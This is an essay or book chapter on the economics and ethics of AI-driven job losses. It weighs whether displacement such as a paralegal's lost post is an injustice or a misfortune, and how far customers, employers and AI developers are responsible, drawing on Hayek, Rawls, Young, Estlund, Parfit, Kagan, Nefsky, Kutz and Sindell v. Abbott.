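In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) offer a rival model in which a firm's best choice depends on what other firms do. They consider a local market, such as a city, where the owners of firms and the suppliers of AI spend their extra income elsewhere. Firms choose between using AI to help a human team and using it to replace much of that team. The human team costs more but earns more from each additional customer, for example because it can tailor the service.

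Suppose that automating saves each firm in a town $600,000 a year in wages, half of which workers would have spent at the town's firms. For every dollar of local demand, a firm with a full team earns 30 cents more than an automated one, before paying its staff. If the other firms keep their teams, each firm faces demand of $2.1 million, so its team brings in an extra $630,000 and is worth keeping. If the others automate, demand falls to $1.8 million per firm, the team brings in only $540,000 extra, and the firm makes more money by automating too.

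Either outcome can sustain itself, so firms' expectations can affect which one occurs. Firms may automate because they expect other firms to automate and customers to disappear, and by automating they help bring this about. They might keep their staff if they expected other firms to do the same. In a town like this, a manager who says that competitors' layoffs left the firm no choice may be telling the truth. Confident public predictions that every company will soon replace its staff could also do some harm.

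Banerjee and Wang treat the layoff trap as a special case, in which workers' spending has too little effect on firms to change which choice is more profitable. How much AI can do unsupervised partly determines which model fits. In their illustration, based loosely on American professional services, firms do best to keep their teams when AI needs a fair amount of supervision. When AI is highly autonomous, firms could end up either keeping their teams or automating. When it is more autonomous still, each firm does best to automate whatever the others do. Falling wages narrow the range in which both outcomes are possible, because they make it cheaper to rebuild a team.

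There isn't much evidence yet that either process is under way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that this pattern would take faster and larger displacement than has happened so far, and they present the trap as a vulnerability, not a current crisis. The fall in hiring of young people in France and at the American firms in the payroll data doesn't require such a trap. It could result from firms saving money on junior staff, each for its own reasons, without losing any customers.

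## Deciding whether the loss is an injustice or a misfortune

Suppose AI did keep Lena from getting a junior post, because the law firms in her city found they could save money by hiring fewer beginners. She is worse off than she would have been. But people can be worse off without being wronged, as when a drought ruins a farmer or a baker loses customers to a rival with better bread. If Lena's loss is like theirs, other people may still have reason to help her, but she has no complaint against anyone.

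### Hayek on outcomes that nobody chose

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case for treating unintended market losses as misfortunes rather than injustices in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). He argued that only human conduct can be just or unjust. Someone who divides a cake among children can do it unjustly because she decides who gets what, but nobody decides how incomes are distributed in a market. The distribution results from the decisions of millions of people to buy, sell, hire or move, and none of them intends the overall pattern or could have predicted it. Hayek thought that calling the pattern unjust made no more sense than calling a stone moral.

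He also thought that people learn from changes in pay and vacancies where others need their work. If firms no longer want junior paralegals, school-leavers have a good reason to train for something else, and a promise to protect every paralegal's income would remove that reason. Lena has also benefited when other people lost their jobs through the same process. Her clothes and phone are cheap partly because manufacturers learned to make them with fewer workers. Hayek considered it inconsistent to accept such gains and then protest one's own loss.

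His point about signals is sound, but a government can let the number of junior posts fall and still pay for Lena to retrain. The point about past gains depends on how large they were. Wong (2025), in *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, cites an estimate that trade with China raised the purchasing power of the average American household by $1,500 a year between 2000 and 2007. Jobs in the industries that lost out paid about $40,000 a year. A household that lost one of those jobs would need almost 27 years of cheaper goods to make up for one year's pay.

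Hayek's main argument has a more serious weakness. He accepted that the rules of a market can be just or unjust, even if its results cannot. Legislatures write those rules and can roughly predict the results. In a passage that Estlund quotes, the political philosopher John Rawls observed that separate transactions tend to erode "background justice" even when everyone acts fairly. Suppose a city's forty small law firms merge over twenty years into three. Every sale is lawful, voluntary and at a fair price. A new lawyer who refused a bad offer could once have tried thirty-nine other firms, but now she has only two. Nobody cheated her, and no buyer or seller could have been expected to prevent this. Rawls concluded that a society needs institutions, such as inheritance taxes, that keep correcting these background conditions. Hayek's objection doesn't apply to such institutions, because people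 choose whether to have them.

Hayek wanted the state to guarantee a minimum income to people who could not earn one in the market, though he did not regard it as compensation for an unjust result. So someone can agree with him entirely about Lena and still think the government owes her protection from destitution.

### Losses that are somebody else's gain

Many economists have a different reason for treating such losses as unobjectionable. When a second bakery opens and the price of a loaf falls from £3 to £2.50, the first baker loses 50p on each loaf she still sells and her customer gains 50p. Economists call this effect a pecuniary externality because it reaches people only through prices. In a well-functioning market, it transfers money from one person to another without any overall loss. Factory smoke is different because it damages the neighbours' health without giving anyone else a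 matching gain. On this view, a government should act to reduce the smoke but should not interfere with competition between the bakers.

Theft is also a transfer, so the fact that someone else gained what the baker lost has no bearing on whether the loss is fair. It shows only that the total has not shrunk. Wong cites a further estimate that trade with China gave American consumers about $411,000 in purchasing power for every job it displaced, which is ten times the annual pay. Consumers could have compensated all of those workers for years and kept most of the gain. But Wong points out that the people who lost their jobs are unlikely to be the ones who gained most, and compensation that others could have paid them but didn't does not help them.

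The total can also shrink, even after we count what customers gain. In the ten-firm case, which uses the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, workers lose $232.75 million a year compared with a world without automation, while customers gain about $116 million from lower prices and owners gain about $6 million. Nobody gains the remaining $111 million or so, which equals what the firms spend on integrating the AI.

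This result depends on how much of their pay the displaced workers recover. If new work replaced 80 per cent of it instead of 30 per cent, they would lose $69 million, while customers would gain $34.5 million and owners $88 million, a net gain of about $53 million. The economists' argument is therefore strongest where displaced workers soon find comparable jobs, which is also where those workers have the least to complain about.

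### Losing in a fair competition

Tom Parr, a political theorist at the University of Warwick, has a better defence of automation, because it does not require him to deny that market outcomes can be unjust. He relies on the idea of a competition harm, a loss someone suffers because another person competed successfully within accepted rules. The candidate who gets a job harms the runner-up in this sense without wronging her. According to Wong, Parr treats such harms as permissible if and only if there is good reason to preserve the competition, and thinks a firm that automates is merely playing its role "within a justifiable system of rules."

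Writing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, Parr imagines two identical start-ups. One grows by hiring staff and the other by buying new technology. Some people think the second firm should pay a special tax because it disadvantaged the people it would otherwise have employed. Parr replies that if failing to benefit those people is enough to make the firm liable, then anyone who could have set up a profitable business and didn't may be liable too.

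This is a strong reply in Lena's case, since no firm had ever employed her. It is weaker for someone who spent fifteen years learning one firm's systems, took out a mortgage relying on the job, and then lost it to software. Neither start-up has any staff to dismiss, so the example can't show that dismissing people is as innocent as never hiring them.

The defence also depends on whether the rules are justifiable, and Parr's own standards are demanding. *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation* (Parr 2022) holds that we can embrace automation so long as we compensate the people whose livelihoods it destroys by creating new job opportunities. *Justice in the Labor Market* (Parr 2025, Blog of the APA) argues that labour market policy should aim, within limits, to give people equal bargaining power. If people judge the drawbacks too great, policy should instead protect those with less power from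 the resulting disadvantages. After eighty rejections, Lena has almost no bargaining power. If her government neither improves her position nor protects her from the consequences, the rules fail by Parr's standards. The firms might still be blameless because they followed the rules, but that would not make Lena's loss fair.

Someone might instead justify the rules by their efficiency. Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (Parr, 2022) explains that a defender of automation would then have to show that it produces gains we could not get otherwise, that those gains make up for the disadvantages it causes, and that giving the least advantaged a larger share would endanger the gains themselves. Parr finds this defense unconvincing in a wide range of cases. The last condition is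 especially hard to establish, because a government would normally have to try giving the least advantaged a larger share to find out.

Parr also doubts that the principle can guide policy. A paralegal who loses her job loses both an income and a position of responsibility, and Rawls doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. So a government that can afford either retraining or higher benefits, but not both, can't tell which one the principle favours. Parr prefers to ask what protection people would have bought if they could all have insured against unemployment on equal terms.

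### Young's definition, and unemployment that fits it

Young went further than Parr, because she thought that a moral wrong could result even when everyone kept to accepted rules. Wong divides her definition of structural injustice into three conditions:

- **Domination or deprivation.** Social processes put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and exercise their capacities.
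- **Enrichment.** The same processes enable others to dominate, or give them a wide range of opportunities to develop and exercise their own capacities.
- **Non-individuation.** The wrong is distinct from the wrongful act of an individual or the repressive policy of a state. It results from many people and institutions pursuing their own goals, mostly within accepted rules.

Wong argues that structural unemployment can meet all three conditions. Structural unemployment comes from a lasting mismatch between the available jobs and the people looking for work, rather than from a recession or an ordinary gap between jobs. He limits his claim to large-scale, involuntary, non-seasonal unemployment in advanced economies.

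People who lose their jobs to automation often fall behind on their bills, lose confidence and struggle to plan their lives. Many also lose social standing. The longer they are out of work, the harder it is to get back, because they lose touch with people who might have helped and employers are wary of them. Meanwhile, owners have lower costs, consumers pay less, and workers whose skills complement the new machines earn more. Employers also gain power over the staff they keep, since people whom a machine could replace can't easily ask for a rise. On non-individuation, Wong says that automation was not the decision of one or two people, and that a manager who cuts costs is doing what shareholders hired her to do.

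His argument about domination is the least convincing part. He counts exclusion from paid work as domination, although people can be excluded without anyone having the kind of power over them that a bad boss has. But this doesn't affect his conclusion, because Young's first condition requires either domination or deprivation.

Whether Lena meets the definition depends on what happens to her next. If she is working as a care assistant within a year, she has lost the career she trained for, but it would be an exaggeration to say she lacks the means to develop her capacities. If she and thousands like her are still out of work after three years and can't afford to retrain, the definition fits them well. Wong excludes people who freely choose not to retrain, but not those who can't afford it or don't know how. The overall fall of about 2 per cent in young people's employment at the American payroll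 firms doesn't show that many of them are in this second situation.

Wong rejects the view that structural unemployment is natural and therefore no injustice. The "natural rate" is the unemployment that remains even when demand is high, and that governments can't reduce by stimulating demand without setting off inflation. Wong argues that this rate depends on decisions about education, tariffs and which industries to support. He cites research that puts the American rate between about 4.5 and 5.5 per cent over the past hundred years. A sceptic could fairly reply that the rate has moved little for a century of changing policy. Still, one percentage point of today's American labour force is about 1.7 million people. Even if the rate were fixed, there would still be a choice about who bears it. A rate of 5 per cent could mean that the same people are out of work for years, or that many people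 are each out of work for a few weeks.

Wong also rejects blaming employers. He argues that firms have no general duty to keep their workers, because each side agreed to the contract for its own advantage. He doesn't blame the workers either, since few of them control the pace of automation or can easily pay for new training. One objection is that employers and governments were negligent because they could have retrained people and didn't. Wong replies that they usually had other good uses for the money. But that excuses a ministry only if it weighed retraining against its other priorities.

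Wong shows that some unemployment fits Young's definition, but someone who thinks Lena is merely unlucky can accept this and still deny that everything that fits the definition is unjust. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman made the same objection to Young's treatment of Sandy, and Estlund agrees with him. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, similarly finds it unclear what the "injustice" in McKeown's account consists of.

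### Estlund's dilemma

Estlund tests whether something is a wrong by asking whether it warrants "grievance attitudes", his term for resentment, indignation and similar responses that fit a wrong but not a mere misfortune. Someone who gets angry at a stone after stubbing a toe on it is making a kind of mistake. If Lena's resentment is a mistake of that kind, knowing so matters to her and to everyone who has to live with the politics that such resentment produces.

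Estlund published a revised version of his 2020 paper in the journal *Ethics* in 2024. Collins's reply, *Rage Against the Machine*, quotes the article's central problem, the "reach/grievance dilemma." If injustice requires culprits, it excludes many of the cases that people want it to cover, such as persistent gaps between races or sexes that no one's misconduct fully explains. If it doesn't require culprits, it can include those cases, but then it is unclear what entitles the victims to resent anything. Young tried to avoid both problems with what Estlund calls a "hybrid view," on which injustice is a wrong but does not depend on individual wrongdoing.

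Estlund's main argument against the hybrid view compares social structure with hurricane damage. If a storm destroyed half the cheap flats in a city, a tenant there could face the same shortage, high rents and unaffordable deposit as Sandy, while the owners of the surviving flats did very well. As long as nobody had neglected the flood defences, she would have no one and nothing to resent. Yet who has a home, and who has power over whom, could be exactly the same as in Sandy's city, so that pattern alone can't warrant resentment. If Sandy's situation does warrant it, the reason must involve its social causes, and he asks what that reason could be when nobody involved did wrong.

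Estlund argues in the 2020 draft that even domination can result from a natural disaster. In his example, a hurricane wipes out the police force in a town called Plainville, along with any chance of replacing it for several years. The strong can then mug the weak without fear of punishment, and on an influential definition, being able to interfere with someone with impunity is enough for domination.

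The published article also describes a patient who will die unless Dr Slice cuts him open today and Dr Patch then patches him up. Neither surgeon can do the other's job, and both refuse to operate. Each has an excuse, because cutting the patient open would only hurt him if nobody patched him up, and there is nothing to patch if nobody cuts. Estlund adds that both refuse because they are racists and the patient is Black. He distinguishes their vile attitudes from their conduct, and holds that neither surgeon acted wrongly given what the other was going to do. The patient dies although the two could easily have saved him. A law firm might offer a similar excuse, that one more junior post would hardly have helped Lena's generation while all the other firms kept theirs closed.

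Everyone's failure to help afterwards can't explain what was wrong before anyone failed to help, because a duty to put a situation right arises only once the situation exists. Estlund calls this the "unjust already" problem. Wong discusses a proposal that faces it, by the philosopher Mark Reiff, for whom unemployment is unjust unless it would be unreasonable to expect the government to do anything more about it.

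This is a good objection to Young, who thought that Sandy's situation was unjust from the start. It is weaker against the view that Lena was unlucky at first, and that her government wronged her later by ignoring a problem it could have eased. That view seems sensible for many economic losses. It requires a culprit, but Estlund thinks culprits are easier to find than Young supposed. People can be culpable for what they failed to do, for carelessness, and for objectionable attitudes. They can also be dead by the time the harm occurs. If a builder ignored the building code and the house collapses decades later, he has wronged the people inside.

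People who are now dead played a large part in causing racial inequality, much of which goes back to openly racist laws and decisions. They had much less to do with Lena's difficulties, which began after 2022. Some of the laws that make her difficulties worse are old, but nearly all the people who could have responded to AI are alive, and many of them hold office.

### Whether a structure can be resented

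Collins defends the hybrid view by disputing Estlund's account of what a structure is. Estlund treats a structure as a state of affairs, such as an unequal distribution of flats, that could have had any number of causes. Collins treats it as an object that lasts through time and consists of people in roles, connected by relations such as authority and dependence. The structure can survive when the people in it are replaced. For example, when a law firm partner who has stopped hiring beginners retires, her successor takes over the same role, with the same power over applicants and the same clients asking for smaller bills.

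On this account, hurricane damage isn't a social structure. A storm merely causes a shortage of flats, whereas people make up a social structure, as clay makes up a statue, and keep it going by what they do. Collins thinks this is enough to make the structure a suitable target for resentment, even if none of the people in it is.

Collins's explanation depends on distinguishing the target of a grievance from its audience. Lena may direct her anger at the way the profession treats beginners, while the people who hear it are partners, clients and officials. They may come to see the treatment of beginners differently without concluding that they have done wrong. Her anger can also serve as a protest and as a sign of her commitment to a fairer standard. Philosophers have proposed each of these effects as the point of blame, and Collins argues that resentment is warranted when it serves that point.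 She denies that anger is warranted whenever it is useful, because only these purposes count.

Collins also doubts that the two surgeons are an example of structural injustice. She points out that both might be Black and that their attitudes might have nothing to do with their social positions. The case would be structural only if their roles steered them towards refusing and so made them less culpable. This is a fair point about the example, but it doesn't settle whether the patient's family may resent what happened.

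Her account has more trouble with anger when the angry person demands an answer. Several philosophers think that people who resent something want an apology, a justification or some sign of remorse from it, and a labour market can't give any of these. Collins replies that people in the structure can answer on its behalf, as a head of state can apologise for something the state did centuries ago. But a state is a group agent, with procedures that authorise someone to speak for it, while the firms in Lena's city are an unorganised collection. A senior partner who apologised for the disappearance of junior posts could commit her own firm to doing better, but nobody has authorised her to speak for the other firms.

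Harmless structures, such as chess leagues, also consist of people in roles, and a player who finishes last has no reason to resent the league. Collins therefore needs some way to tell which structures are unjust, which is what the person who thinks Lena merely unlucky wanted to know. At most, Collins has shown that a structure can be a proper target of resentment. To decide whether the market for junior paralegals is one, we have to ask again whether its rules are justifiable.

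An example in Estlund's draft suggests what might separate an injustice from a misfortune. Suppose some employers in a society tend to hire men, others tend to hire women, and many have no preference. A pandemic kills mostly employers who prefer women or have no preference. The survivors hire as they did before, without any fault, but women now find it harder to get work. Estlund concludes that this pattern can't warrant resentment by itself, because a disease produced it. That is plausible in the first year. Ten years later, a woman who still can't find work could reasonably resent the situation, whatever its origin, if people could have changed it with modest effort or expense and never tried. Collins can explain why her resentment has a target. But the most natural explanation of why it is justified is that particular people, such as legislators, should have acted, and Estlund would call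 them culprits.

Collins's more cautious fallback position is that even if indignation and resentment aren't fitting responses to a structure, disapproval, disappointment or contempt might be, because a structure can embody practices and ideas that resemble a bad character. This position is easier to accept, although people can also be disappointed by things that wrong nobody.

In *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, a talk to an online philosophy seminar, Estlund (2025) argued that structures seem wrong, even if they aren't, because they closely resemble the results of somebody's wrongdoing. Just as a person on a ledge she knows to be safe may still feel in danger, we may sense a wrongdoer where we know there is none. These cases also tend to have beneficiaries, which leads people to ask who gained, as if looking for a suspect. In Lena's story, clients got smaller bills and a software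 company made a sale.

If Estlund is right, the feeling that someone has robbed Lena is not evidence that she suffered a wrong, though she may still have suffered one. We can test whether the ledge holds, but any comparable test for injustice relies on moral judgement somewhere. Anger at structures is central to the lives of many victims, so Collins thinks a theory of resentment should take account of it from the beginning, instead of starting with individual wrongdoers and then finding that nothing else qualifies.

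A third option is to stop treating resentment as the test. Sankaran (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales*, argues that some morally important features of a society appear only at large scale, and that we miss them if we judge only agents and their actions. He supports this with historical cases in which people had similar motives but different institutions led to morally different outcomes. Estlund accepts that one could call a structure unjust without claiming that it warrants grievance, but he considers this a substantial revision of what people normally mean. On this view, Lena could say that her society is badly arranged and ought to change, but not that anyone or anything has wronged her.

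### What a displaced worker can claim

Suppose Martin, a paralegal, earned $50,000 until his firm replaced him with software, and he now earns $32,000 in a warehouse. The state guarantees everyone a minimum income of $20,000. If Martin's loss is a misfortune and the state owes the unlucky only Hayek's minimum, it owes Martin nothing, because his income is well above that. He can ask voters to be more generous, but they may reasonably decide to help flood victims or disabled people first.

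If his loss is an injustice, he has a claim even though he isn't poor. He can demand a share of the gains from automation or a change in the rules that cost him $18,000 a year, and a government can't refuse merely because other people are worse off. He can also reasonably be angry, which would be a mistake if his loss were only a misfortune.

The more defensible view is that a loss like Martin's is unjust when it results from rules that nobody could justify to the people who lose by them, not simply because it happened or because others gained from it. The clearest case is a government that could protect those people at reasonable cost and does not. This view keeps what is right in Parr's defence of competition and in Rawls's point about fair transactions. It also lets Martin resent the people who maintain the rules, so he doesn't need Collins's account to justify his anger. Its drawback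 is that some of Young's cases, perhaps including Sandy's, are unjust only if lawmakers or voters have failed in their duties.

Deciding whether Martin's loss is an injustice or a misfortune doesn't settle what he can ask of his old firm. The firm may have done nothing wrong by following unjust rules, and even under just rules it may owe him money because it broke his contract or dismissed him carelessly.

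## Deciding whether a single contribution counts

Even if the shortage of junior posts in Lena's city is an injustice, everyone who contributed to it can offer the excuse that it would have happened anyway. People mean different things by this. A client who moved to a cheaper, automated law firm may mean that her old firm would have hired just as few beginners if she had stayed. A partner may admit that his firm's cuts had an effect, but say it was too small for anybody to notice. The people who sold the software may accept that it eliminated many junior jobs, but add that a competitor would have sold the firms something similar.

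People can excuse an act by saying that it changed nothing, that it changed too little to notice, or that someone else would have done it. The client needs to know how her old firm reacts to losing business. The partner needs a reason to ignore small effects, and the software company needs to know what its competitors would have done.

### Effects too small to notice

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act's effects can matter morally even when nobody can perceive them. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly raises the current running through a thousand victims. No single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses leave the victims in agony. If each torturer were responsible only for the difference his victims could feel, none of them would have done anything wrong. Parfit concluded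 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

Parfit changed his mind a few years later. In his rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. One problem was how to say who belongs to the group. (Does a law firm that never employed juniors belong to the set of firms that aren't hiring them?) He now preferred a simpler explanation, that each torturer makes every victim's pain slightly worse and these tiny harms add up.

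Parfit supported this with a story about a torturer's nephew, who gets the chance to press a button when the machines are already half charged. His uncle says lightning charged them, but it might have been the other torturers. Pressing the button does the same thing to the victims either way, and Parfit thought it equally wrong. If he was right, a law firm has the same reason to keep a junior post whether the city's other posts disappeared because of AI or high interest rates.

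Some people doubt that pain can get worse without feeling worse. Parfit noted that his argument is less controversial when the harm is a trivial loss of money, which is the more relevant case here. Suppose a dismissed paralegal spends $17,500 less a year, and the reduction is spread evenly over 5,000 local businesses. Each business loses $3.50, which no owner would notice, but together they lose $17,500. So "too small to notice" is a poor excuse for causing losses of income.

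A contribution that has no effect is different from one that has a tiny effect. In another of Parfit's examples, many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will take it to thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man one more drop, and Parfit thinks this is reason enough to add it. But if the cart is already full, an extra pint spills over the side, so there is no reason to pour it in.

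Even an act that changed nothing can be wrong if the person had no way of knowing it would change nothing. Parfit imagines two men who independently shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man shortened his life, but each had every reason to think he would. Similarly, a firm that closed its junior posts expecting to put people out of work isn't excused if it later learns that they would have lost their jobs anyway.

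### The expected effect of one purchase

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that people who think their purchases change nothing have usually forgotten about small chances of large effects. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25, but the reasoning also works for jobs. Suppose a translation agency has one translator for each large contract and closes an office of 20 people whenever it has lost another 20 contracts to automated services. Most clients who switch have no effect on anybody's job. But one purchase in 20 triggers the loss of 20 jobs, so the expected effect of each purchase, meaning the size of the effect multiplied by its probability, is

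1/20 × 20 jobs = 1 job.

This is the same as if the agency dismissed one translator each time a client left.

Kagan points out that the twentieth client is no more responsible than the other 19, because if she had stayed, the next one to leave would have taken her place. Whether any one client makes a difference depends on the total number who leave. If 67 clients leave, three offices close, and no single client could have saved one by staying. But if exactly 60 leave, any one of them could have saved 20 jobs. A client who doesn't know the total has about a 1 in 20 chance of being in the second situation, so the expected effect of her leaving is still the loss of one job. Kagan accepts that if she somehow knew for certain that 66 others were leaving, she would do no harm by joining them.

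Kagan thinks the torturers are in the same position as the clients. Suppose we ask a victim after each press whether he is in pain. He says no at the beginning and yes at the end, so some press must change his answer, and that press makes a difference he can feel. Each torturer therefore risks being the one who makes that difference. Someone might object that the victim's answer could change because he is unsure what to call a faint sensation, even if he feels nothing new.

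In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Mark Budolfson (2018) accepts that thresholds exist but denies that we can work out the odds so easily. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's method would give each purchase a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, or one shirt on average. But a customer who knows Richard's sales history knows that sales are nowhere near 18,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

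Budolfson argues that real supply chains have this kind of slack at every stage, as when a supermarket throws away unsold meat. The translation agency might have slack too. If it usually has enough spare work to absorb a year's departures, the chance that losing one client closes an office might be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20. The expected effect would then be 20/1,000, or a fiftieth of a job.

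This is a good objection to treating Kagan's sum as a general rule, but it depends on knowing that the threshold is far away. That assumption is reasonable in a stable trade, though much less so in one that is shrinking quickly, where the agency may close several offices in a year and nobody can predict how many. A client there has no particular reason to think the threshold for the next closure is far away, so Kagan's figure of one job is the better estimate.

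Neither figure is enough to decide whether she should switch, because Kagan condemns a purchase only if its expected harm outweighs its expected good. If automated translation saves her $35,000 a year, she may spend the money on something else that employs people. An expected loss of one translator's job therefore doesn't imply an expected loss of one job across the economy, although that may not help the translator.

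### Employers affect the number of jobs directly

An employer doesn't need to work out odds in this way, because it decides directly whether to cut jobs. In the ten-firm case, a firm that limits its automation to the level best for all the owners keeps 315 people in work, so its choice makes a difference. Its rivals automate the same number of jobs whatever it does, so it also can't claim that someone else would have cut those 315.

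Outside the basic model, the firm might lose some of its customers to rivals. Suppose a firm keeps ten junior posts, loses work to cheaper competitors and later has to cut four of those posts. It has still kept six, and the total across all the firms is higher if the competitors hire people to do the extra work.

A law firm in Lena's city can still say that one more post would probably have gone to someone other than Lena. But it could truthfully say the same to each of the 400 applicants, even though there would be one fewer job.

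### Helping without making a difference

Suppose Budolfson is right about a particular client, and her contract has almost no chance of saving anyone's job. Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that the client may still have a reason to stay with the agency, because an act can help to bring about an outcome without changing what the outcome is. Staying can be progress towards keeping the office open, even if the client's choice doesn't affect whether it stays open.

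Not every contribution helps in this sense. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes two starving hikers who reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. Three people pass by, one with a five-dollar bill, one with a ten-dollar bill and one with only a quarter. The two bills together buy three bars. The quarter can't buy another bar, whatever the other two people put in, so adding it is pointless.

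For Nefsky, whether a contribution helps depends on whether the outcome is still open. If the office might close because too few clients stay, each client who stays helps. If the owners have already signed the papers to close it, or a rich investor has promised to keep it running regardless, staying is as useless as the quarter.

Fanciullo's title, *What Is the Point of Helping?*, is a fair question to ask about this account. If things will almost certainly go the same way whatever the client does, it is hard to see why helping should be worth much to her. Nefsky explains why contributing isn't silly, but Kagan's sum indicates how much it matters. A client might reasonably pay an extra $100 to help keep the office open, but to justify an extra $35,000, she would want some idea of how many jobs her money could be expected to save.

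### Whether rival firms share a project

Christopher Kutz (2000) argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that a person can be accountable for a harm without making any difference to it. He holds everyone who took part in the bombing of Dresden accountable for the firestorm, although no single bomber made a significant difference. They are accountable because they intended to do their part in something the group was doing.

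Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, explains this kind of intention with Kutz's example of a picnic. You buy the cheese and I buy the wine, and we can both say "we had a picnic" because each of us aimed at it. She also retells his story of an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. The engineer may dislike this, but Kutz thinks he can't disown what the company does by saying he only works on modules.

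Each law firm in Lena's city made its own decision to stop hiring beginners, and each would probably be glad if the others kept training them, since it could hire them once they had some experience. That is close to the opposite of the shared aim that people have when they picnic together. Kutz recognises this difficulty in *Problematic Accountability*, a later chapter of the same book. Polluters together do great damage, but they do not intentionally take part in a joint act of pollution, so his usual grounds for holding them accountable are missing.

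This would change if the firms agreed to stop hiring juniors, or set up a jointly owned service to do the work juniors used to do. People within a single firm already share a project, so a manager who plans the cuts and a consultant who helps her can't each say that the other did it. But they share only the firm's decision about its own posts, which doesn't make them accountable for all the posts lost across the city.

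*Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Brian Lawson, 2011) widens Kutz's principle so that people can be to blame if they knowingly take part in a collective harm. This could help Lena, because the partners probably know what other firms are doing, but knowingly adding to something isn't always taking part in it. In Nefsky's example, two villains are raising the water in a canal to drown a man who can't swim. If you jump in to save him, you knowingly raise the water very slightly, but it would be absurd to call you an accomplice.

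Nefsky also objects to relying on participation. If staying with the translation agency is useless, it is odd to call it doing one's part to save jobs. And if doing one's part only means showing support, a client could do it by holding up a banner outside the agency while buying the automated service. Participation seems to matter most when the contribution could have done some good or harm, and whether it could have is the point in dispute.

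Katz, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, also doubts that buying something counts as joining a group action. He argues instead that a purchase can help cause a harm even when there were far more purchases than the harm required. He may be right about causes, but Nefsky would say that a superfluous contribution gives the buyer no reason to act differently.

### When someone else would have done it

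AI developers are in the best position to say that someone else would have done it, because several companies sell similar products. Bernard Williams's story of George the chemist, which Nefsky discusses, raises the same issue. George can take a job developing chemical weapons, and if he refuses, someone with fewer scruples will take it. Many people think he still has a strong reason to refuse. Nefsky treats this as a separate problem from the others. One person's work can clearly do harm in this case, and the puzzle is why George should refuse the job if the harm will happen anyway.

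The developer's claim is often only partly true. If a competitor would have released an equally good product three months later, the developer brought the losses forward by three months. A worker who loses $35,000 a year therefore loses an extra $8,750. The competitor's product might also have been more expensive or less capable, in which case firms would have replaced fewer people with it.

A developer can be right that another will release its product anyway, and the result can still be troubling. Suppose two developers would both prefer to wait until governments have set up retraining schemes, but each releases its product now because it is certain that the other will. Each is right about the other, but they could have agreed to wait. Parfit's 1988 draft allows that, judged by results, each can act rightly while the two together act wrongly. Parfit adds that only individuals can be blamed,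 so if each is blameless, nobody is to blame.

The views therefore give different verdicts on the same people:

| View | Customer | Employer | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's principle of 1984 | Counts, if the purchases together do harm | Counts, if the cuts together do harm | Counts, if the sales together do harm |
| Kagan | Counts by its expected effect, often close to the average | Counts for each post cut | Counts for whatever a competitor would not have done |
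| Budolfson's objection | Often close to nothing | Little affected, because the firm controls its own posts | Applies only if slack makes a sale unlikely to change the number of jobs |
| Nefsky | Staying can help while jobs are still at stake | Keeping posts helps | Holding back can help unless the outcome is already settled |
| Kutz | Not accountable without a shared project | Accountable for the firm's own cuts, not the city's | Accountable if it joins a client's plan to replace staff |

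Kagan, Budolfson and Kutz disagree most about customers. Kagan may hold a client responsible for the loss of a whole job because of a purchase that Budolfson thinks is harmless and Kutz thinks is not part of any joint act. A developer's responsibility depends largely on the details of the sale. A developer that sends its own staff to a law firm to redesign the work of the firm's junior lawyers takes part in the firm's plan, even if a competitor would otherwise have done so. One that sells the same general-purpose assistant to the public shares no such plan with its customers.

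The case against employers is the strongest, but it shows only that their choices make a difference. A firm that cuts a job may still have had a good enough reason.

### Dividing a bill without tracing causes

Courts have sometimes made companies pay without proof of which one caused a particular injury. The leading decision is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which Justice Mosk (1980) wrote for a divided Supreme Court of California. While pregnant with Judith Sindell, her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriages. Sindell later developed a malignant tumour and blamed the drug. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years nobody could tell which company's pills her mother had taken.

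Sindell argued that the companies had acted together, since they relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. Mosk rejected this because companies in most industries learn from each other, and such parallel or imitative conduct isn't a common plan. The law's position here is the same as Kutz's on rival firms.

She also relied on *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 case in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man and one of them hit him in the eye. The court held both hunters liable unless one could clear himself. Mosk thought applying this rule unchanged would be unfair to the DES makers, because only five of the 200 were before the court on appeal, and perhaps none of them had made the pills.

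His solution was to divide the damages by market share. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. (One company had already escaped by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born.) She was asking for $1 million, so a company with 40 per cent of the market would pay $400,000. That company might have had nothing to do with her injury, as the dissenting judge, Frank Richardson, complained. But over hundreds of similar cases, it would pay for roughly as much harm as its own pills had done.

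In his 1984 chapter, Parfit argues that people shouldn't decide what to do by their share of the total. Suppose five people save 25 lives together, but four would have been enough. The fifth saves nobody by staying, so he should leave if he could save somebody else. But an equal share would credit him with five lives, which seems to imply that he should stay. This objection doesn't apply to Mosk, who used shares to divide a bill after the harm was done, not to guide anyone's actions.

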